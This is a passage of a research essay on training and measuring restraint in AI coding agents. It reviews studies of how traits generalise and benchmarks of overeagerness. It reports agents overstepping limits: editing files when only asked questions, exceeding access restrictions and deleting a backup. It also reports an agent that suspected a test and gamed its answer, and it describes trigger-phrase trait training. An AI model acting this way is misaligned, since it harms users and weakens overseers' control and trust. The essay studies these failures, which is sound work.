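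For a clean-up task, the reward should instead depend on the code that remains. The deletion leaves 60 tokens and the bypass leaves 108, so penalizing the size of the final program favours the deletion. That penalty alone would also reward removing useful features. The developer would need tests for everything that must be kept, a check that the obsolete code is gone, and some tasks in which code looks unused but isn't, such as an export that only a nightly script uses. The agent would also need to know whether its task is a clean-up or a bug fix, because it shouldn't shrink the whole file when fixing a bug.

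Correctly declining to make a change is harder to score because there may be no patch to test. *Turbo Harness* (2026) offers a partial solution. It trains an editor to adjust the instructions and tools around another AI model, and the editor can explicitly answer that no patch is needed. The training program then runs the unchanged version and uses its score as the editor's reward. On some tasks, though not on the two coding benchmarks, abstaining reduces the reward by 0.05, which encourages the editor to keep trying edits.

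The same rule would work for bug reports. With hidden tests, making no change would earn full reward if the bug is already fixed and none if it is only partly fixed. A small penalty for edit size would discourage pointless changes. The mix of tasks also matters, because an agent that always edits would lose very little reward if only 5% of the reports were out of date.

An agent may also misread the evidence if its training always contained something to fix. Fu describes a case recorded by Cursor, a coding tool company, in which an agent couldn't reproduce a reported bug because the software already included the fix. The agent concluded that it was probably being tested and looked for the existing fix to use as its answer. Telling a real user that the bug was gone would have been the useful response.

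Hidden tests can't determine whether a feature should be declined. A developer could collect requests that maintainers have labelled as redundant or needed, and score the agent's choice to build or decline each one. The scores determine how sure the agent has to be that a feature is redundant before it should decline. Suppose building a needed feature or declining a redundant one earns 1, building a redundant one earns 0, and declining a needed one earns −1. If *p* is the probability that the feature is redundant, the expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) for declining and 1 − *p* for building. Declining is then better only when *p* is above two thirds. If wrongly declining also earned 0, the threshold would be one half.

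The reward should also depend on the agent's explanation. Otherwise, an agent that can't build the export button could earn credit by declining to build it whenever the feature happened to be redundant. To make guessing earn much less than checking, a grader could require the agent to name the existing menu, confirm that the menu produces the file the user needs, and offer to build the button anyway.

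## Whether restraint carries over as a character trait

A developer who wants restraint in bug repair, clean-up and feature requests needs separate tasks and a separate reward for each, but much of that work would be unnecessary if restraint learned in one spread to the others. There are two hypotheses about whether it does.

Restraint may be one disposition, or it may be a set of separate habits that people call by one name. If it is one disposition, a model trained to make small repairs to the expenses application would also suggest fewer extra features for it, write a more concise release note, and leave unrelated files alone when someone asked it to tidy a folder. If it is a set of habits, the model would make smaller repairs and otherwise behave as before.

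If restraint does carry over to other tasks, a model could also carry over the lesson that doing less is rewarded. It might then write a release note that leaves out a change users need to know about.

### How other traits spread

Experiments on other traits give some idea of what to expect. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far a behaviour spreads when a model learns it on one subject. They trained five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate faulty answers. Some gave unsafe advice, such as telling a new skateboarder to start with flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. Others were sycophantic, such as one agreeing with a user who thought he should respond to a competitor's legal threat by sending it all of his company's confidential information.

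The researchers trained each model many times with different settings, so some versions learned the fault thoroughly and others barely at all. A judge model then counted how often each version showed the fault on the subject it had trained on and on other subjects. The two rates followed a regular pattern:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here *p* is the share of answers that show the fault. The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The slope β measures how strongly a change on the trained subject shows up on the other subject, and α shifts the line up or down.

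For sycophancy, the slope was about 1 and the intercept was close to zero, so a model that learned to flatter users about the law flattered them about as often on finance, security and sport. Slopes were generally shallower for unsafe advice. When the researchers trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, four of the five models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66, and the fifth had a slope of 0.16.

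The table compares a line like the one for sycophancy (α = 0, β = 1) with a shallower one (α = −0.5, β = 0.5), whose values are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Rate on the trained subject | Rate elsewhere, slope 1 | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 84% | 84% | 50% |
| 98% | 98% | 69% |

Suppose training raises the share of suitably small repairs from 50% to 84%. If restraint spreads as sycophancy does, the share of suitably modest feature proposals would rise by the same amount. With the shallower slope, that share would rise from 31% to 50%. If restraint is a set of separate habits, the slope would be near zero and the proposals would hardly change.

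The line could predict results for a model that the researchers had left out when fitting it, with a median R² (where 1 means perfect prediction) of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Gentler training methods, such as training only a small adapter or penalizing large weights, didn't change the slope much. The change was at most 0.13 in the model they examined most closely. These methods reduced the spread of the fault mostly by making the model learn less of it in the first place.

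Which layers they trained mattered more, at least for unsafe advice. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference. If restraint behaves more like unsafe advice than like sycophancy, a developer who wants it to spread might do better to avoid training only the last layers.

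### Teaching a character or only its results

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained two open models to imitate an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating character. Each set of training questions covered only health, careers or car maintenance. All three traits also appeared on subjects outside the training data, though the evil trait was weaker than the other two.

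Su and colleagues compared models trained on answers from an evil character with models trained on plain wrong advice. The models trained on the evil character showed clear intent to harm on unrelated questions but kept their scores on a general knowledge test. Those trained on wrong advice showed almost no such intent, but their general knowledge got worse. The researchers conclude that a model picks up a general disposition more readily from answers that express one than from answers that are merely wrong.

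This seems to conflict with the finding that unsafe medical advice spreads to other subjects, probably because the two teams counted different things. Mukherjee and colleagues counted dangerous advice, which is what they had trained their models to give. Su and colleagues counted only answers that showed a clear intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts. Such answers are very different from a wrong answer about engine oil. The same training can appear to spread widely or hardly at all, depending on how similar the test is to the training.

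Restraint would raise the same problem, because fixing an unfamiliar bug with a small edit is close to the training, while telling a user that a feature is redundant is much further from it. The comparison also suggests that small patches may teach more when they come with a sentence explaining why the model left the rest of the function unchanged. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

### Why restraint might not follow the pattern

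Neither study tested restraint. Both mostly concern faults, which the models learned by imitation, the method that transferred worst in the repair experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

It may matter less that these traits are undesirable, because good behaviour can also spread. Mukherjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model on truthful answers made it more accurate on questions outside the training data.

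A more serious difference is that these experiments changed the subject but not the kind of work. Every training example was an answer to someone asking for advice or stating a belief, and agreeing with a mistaken user about the law is much like agreeing with one about finance. Going from repairing a function to planning a product changes what the model produces and what counts as too much. Even the slope of 1 for sycophancy is therefore only indirect evidence that restraint would carry over from code to prose.

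A model can also learn a trait that appears mainly when a cue is present. Su and colleagues trained models on 1,000 examples. In half of them, a trigger phrase came before the question and the answer showed the bad character. The other half had the same questions without the phrase, followed by ordinary answers. The trained models showed the trait strongly with the phrase and at close to their usual level without it.

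If the coding stage of a model's training rewards small patches and the conversation stage rewards long answers, the model may learn to be restrained only when given a bug report. This effect would not appear in experiments with a single training stage.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, compared a model's internal activity during answers that show a trait with its activity during answers that don't. Adding the difference to the model's internal activity while it writes can push it toward the trait. They did this for 53 traits in two open models. The traits include "loquacious" and "conscientious", but none for doing only what the task needs.

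All nine traits related to work as an agent, including "resourceful", "autonomous" and "goal-oriented", were already strong in both models, and attempts to strengthen them had little effect. In one test question, another agent has stopped because the user's instructions were ambiguous, and the deadline is close. Asking the user might be the restrained choice, but a judge looking for resourcefulness would probably prefer an answer that continues without asking. The result fits the idea that these models are inclined to act by default. Zeng and colleagues only tried to strengthen the traits, so the result doesn't show how hard it would be to make the models less inclined to act.

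Their method could help compare the two hypotheses. A researcher could extract one direction from restrained and excessive repairs and another from tight and padded reports. If the two directions were similar, and steering the model along the first also tightened its reports, that would be good evidence of a shared disposition.

### Evidence from restraint itself

Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing transfer. They found that a preference for small edits carries over to new kinds of bug and to Java, but these tasks are all still code repair. Comparing the length and complexity of whole programs the models wrote for LiveCodeBench before and after training would show whether models that learn to make small repairs also write simpler new code.

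A second piece of evidence links needless edits to sycophancy. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method in which an agent records what it has tested before it replies to a complaint. The researchers had a user complain about code that was correct. The models made an unnecessary edit after 56% to 80% of these complaints without the method, and after 23% to 50% with it. One model also finished 14 of 20 tasks with the method, compared with 11 without it.

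The agents still responded to valid criticism. In another test, a version of the method that tracks each requirement separately led the agent to revise its work after all 11 valid bug reports about unfinished parts of the code.

The method changes only the prompt, so it isn't evidence of transfer. But it suggests that some needless edits come from giving way to the user, and sycophancy was the trait that spread most completely in the experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues. Training a model to keep to a tested conclusion might therefore reduce needless edits, redundant features and pointless rewrites of a report together. Other kinds of excess, such as checking for input that can't occur, have no obvious counterpart in prose. Restraint may therefore carry over only in part, depending on why the model does too much.

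### Agents that edit when asked a question

Overeagerness is a broader failing than over-editing because it covers any action beyond what the user would expect, including actions unrelated to patch size. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for overeagerness.

Models can behave differently when they suspect a test, so the researchers started from 100 real coding sessions that developers had shared publicly. They cut each session partway through and had the model under test continue the work for up to three exchanges, while another model played the user and made up the results of any commands. A judge compared these continuations with other real sessions and picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time. In the same comparison, the original sessions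 scored 43% and scenarios written from scratch scored 29%.

In one scenario, the user asked only questions, such as how to deploy the program or why part of it was slow, and never asked for a change. The judge recorded whether the agent edited anyway:

| Model | Sessions in which it edited files |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% |

In one session, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen to let a failure pass silently, and whether that would create a duplicate task. Kimi agreed with the criticism and edited three files, and its edits included a change the user had never mentioned. When asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek V4 Pro built it and reported that it was feasible.

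These rates depend on what counts as an edit. A person who checked ten of the judge's verdicts agreed with seven. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, which the judge was instructed to count as edits but the person didn't. If such changes didn't count, a little over half of the flagged cases would remain, after weighting to match the full set of sessions. FixedBench ignores such changes, so its figures aren't directly comparable with these.

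Developers also often phrase requests as questions. In these sessions the agent had written all of the code, and a user who asks such an agent why a page is slow may well want it fixed. Kimi K3 considered this possibility in one session and then edited the file. Answering the question and offering to make the change would have been safer, since the user could have accepted with one word.

The other two scenarios tested whether a model would go past a limit on its access to finish a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often in one and GPT-5.6 Terra in the other, so each of the three models was worst in one scenario. This is weak evidence for separate habits, because the models differed clearly only in the scenario with questions. In the other two, their rates ranged from 1% to 6% and from 87% to 94%, and with 100 sessions per model, differences that small could be due to chance.

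The scenario mattered more than the model. On a scale from 1 to 10 for overall overeagerness, the three models never differed by more than 0.43 points within a scenario, while each model's score varied by 0.47 to 0.67 points between scenarios. About 70% of all sessions got the lowest possible score, so overeagerness was an occasional failure.

When the researchers repeated one of the access scenarios with the limit written into the project's instructions, Kimi K3 still went past it in 13 of 100 sessions, while the other two models respected it every time. Kimi K3 was also the most likely to edit when asked a question. It may have a general tendency to do more than it is asked or allowed to do, but two scenarios aren't enough to establish that.

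### The same model in different tools

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran a larger test with 500 everyday requests, such as tidying a folder. Each could tempt an agent into doing something the user hadn't authorised, such as deleting the only backup of a settings file along with the junk. They tested the same three models inside four coding tools. The table shows how often each combination overstepped:

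| Tool | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 was the worst of the three models at staying within scope in Claude Code and the best in Codex CLI. If staying within scope were a stable character trait, the models should rank the same in both tools. The low rates of out-of-scope actions in OpenHands are easier to explain, because that tool asks before continuing, which prevents some of these actions whatever the model is inclined to do. But Sonnet's rate still varied fivefold across the other three tools, which are all permissive.

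A person reviewed 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the scoring rules had flagged as failures were acceptable. All of these false alarms occurred in one type of scenario.

The amount of unneeded code a model leaves depends much less on the tool. Goel and colleagues compared patches by the same models on the same tasks in different tools. On SWE-bench Verified, three models averaged a necessity precision of 0.926 in Claude Code and 0.923 in GitHub's Copilot tool. On the longer DeepSWE tasks, six OpenAI models averaged 0.787 in Codex CLI and 0.794 in Copilot. Leaving unneeded code therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of the model, while overstepping depends heavily on the model's surroundings. This favours the view that the two are separate habits, though the two studies used different models.

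Instructions affect both. In a smaller set of 76 requests, Qu and colleagues compared prompts that stated what the agent was allowed to touch with otherwise identical prompts that didn't. In Claude Code, stating this reduced overstepping from 16–21% to 0–4%, depending on the model. In the full set, where the scenarios also varied in several other ways, they checked one model and found an effect of only 2.6 percentage points.

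A one-sentence instruction in the prompt also reduces over-editing and needless fixes. This doesn't establish a common trait, because a model that follows instructions well would improve on all three measures even if they had nothing else in common.

### Ranking the same models on several measures

If restraint is one disposition, models that do well on one measure should tend to do well on the others. The studies have few models in common. These are the ones with results on two of four measures:

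| Model | Excess edit distance | Necessity precision | Edited code that was already fixed | Edited when asked only questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.094 | – | 35% | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.438 | – | 60% | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 0.897 | – | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 0.928 | – | 6% |

Sonnet 4.6 looks more restrained than GPT-5 on both measures that compare them, and GPT-5.6 Terra looks more restrained than Kimi K3 on both measures that compare those two. A single disposition would produce this pattern, but the measures would also agree within both pairs by chance one time in four.

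Both comparisons are also less reliable than the table suggests, because the figures come from different tests. Gloaguen and colleagues measured Sonnet's 35% on FixedBench, while GPT-5's 60% comes from *Confident and Wrong* (2026). The latter test had 50 runs per model, so GPT-5's exact rate is uncertain, but every other model edited working code more often, in up to 90% of runs. GPT-5 also made the largest excess edits of the 50 model settings that Zhu and colleagues tried, so a model can evidently rewrite too much when it edits and still be more willing than others to leave working code alone.

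Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra differ only slightly in necessity precision. On DeepSWE, Kimi K3's was slightly higher after Goel and colleagues adjusted for which tasks each model had solved.

Even a single measure of restraint ranks models differently on different work. Goel and colleagues tested 17 models on both SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE. The correlation between the two rankings by necessity precision was 0.59, where 1 would mean the same order. Part of that correlation comes from three closely related Gemini Flash models. Without them, it falls to 0.43, which could be chance with 14 models. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked eighth on SWE-bench Verified and first on DeepSWE. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from first to tenth, although its DeepSWE score is based on only 23 patches.

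Both benchmarks use coding tasks, the same tool and the same scoring method. If going from bug fixes to larger features changes the models' ranking this much, a strong correlation between restraint in code and restraint in prose would be surprising. Comparing finished models also can't settle whether restraint carries over, because developers' training methods differ in many ways at once. A company that trained its models hard for restraint in every kind of work would produce models that score well in all of them, even if nothing carried over from one kind to another.

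### What developers say they train for

Anthropic's approach to character relies partly on the first hypothesis. In its constitution for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, in part because they expect narrow training to affect a model's broader understanding of itself. Their instructions on scope cover essays as well as code.

In 2024, Anthropic described a method of training character. Claude wrote messages relevant to a chosen trait, answered them while shown a description of the trait, and ranked its answers by how well they fit the trait. The company then used the rankings for further training. The traits included curiosity and open-mindedness. A developer could use the same procedure for restraint, with messages about code, reports and event plans, rather than relying on restraint learned from code alone to transfer. The ranking step is the weak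 point, because a model that tends to add things may rank a padded answer first and describe it as thorough.

OpenAI's Model Spec treats scope more as an agreement with the user. Under it, an autonomous agent should keep to limits that both sides understand on which intermediate goals it may pursue and which side effects are acceptable. These limits give the agent clear grounds to leave other files alone, but they help less with a bloated repair inside the one file the user asked about, because every line of that repair is within the agreed scope.

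Developers also describe their models' shortcomings, usually in a system card, a document published with a new model. Lim and Neo quote three such accounts. Moonshot reports "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3, which sometimes makes unexpected decisions when it runs into a minor problem or an ambiguous request. Anthropic reports rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get round restrictions to achieve some version of the user's goal. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised to keep a task running.

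Moonshot suspects that Kimi K3's proactiveness comes from training on long tasks. If so, a disposition learned in one kind of training has already carried over to other work, but it makes the model less restrained. The explanation is plausible, because an agent that stops to ask a question during a long training task may have nobody to answer it. Testing it would require training the same model with and without the long tasks.

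### A direct test

Researchers could test the two hypotheses with the small open models they already use for bug repair. They would train one copy of a model on bug repairs, rewarding correctness and small edits. They would train a second copy on the same bugs, rewarding only correctness, to separate the effect of rewarding small edits from that of additional training. They would then give both copies tasks that were not in the training: extending a program, responding to feature requests, editing a report and answering questions about code.

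Comparing versions of the first copy saved at several points in training would show how restraint in other kinds of work changes as repairs get smaller. Plotting the two rates against each other, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, would give a slope for each kind of work. For example, a slope near 1 for features but near zero for prose would mean that restraint carries over within software but not to prose.

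Half of the new tasks should need an addition. Suppose a model makes 50% of the cuts and 80% of the additions that a set of reports needs before training. After training on small repairs, it makes 70% of the cuts and 60% of the additions. Its reports would be shorter, and the training would look like a clear success if we measured only cuts. But the model's average is 65% both times, so it has learned to write less without getting better at judging when to cut and when to add.
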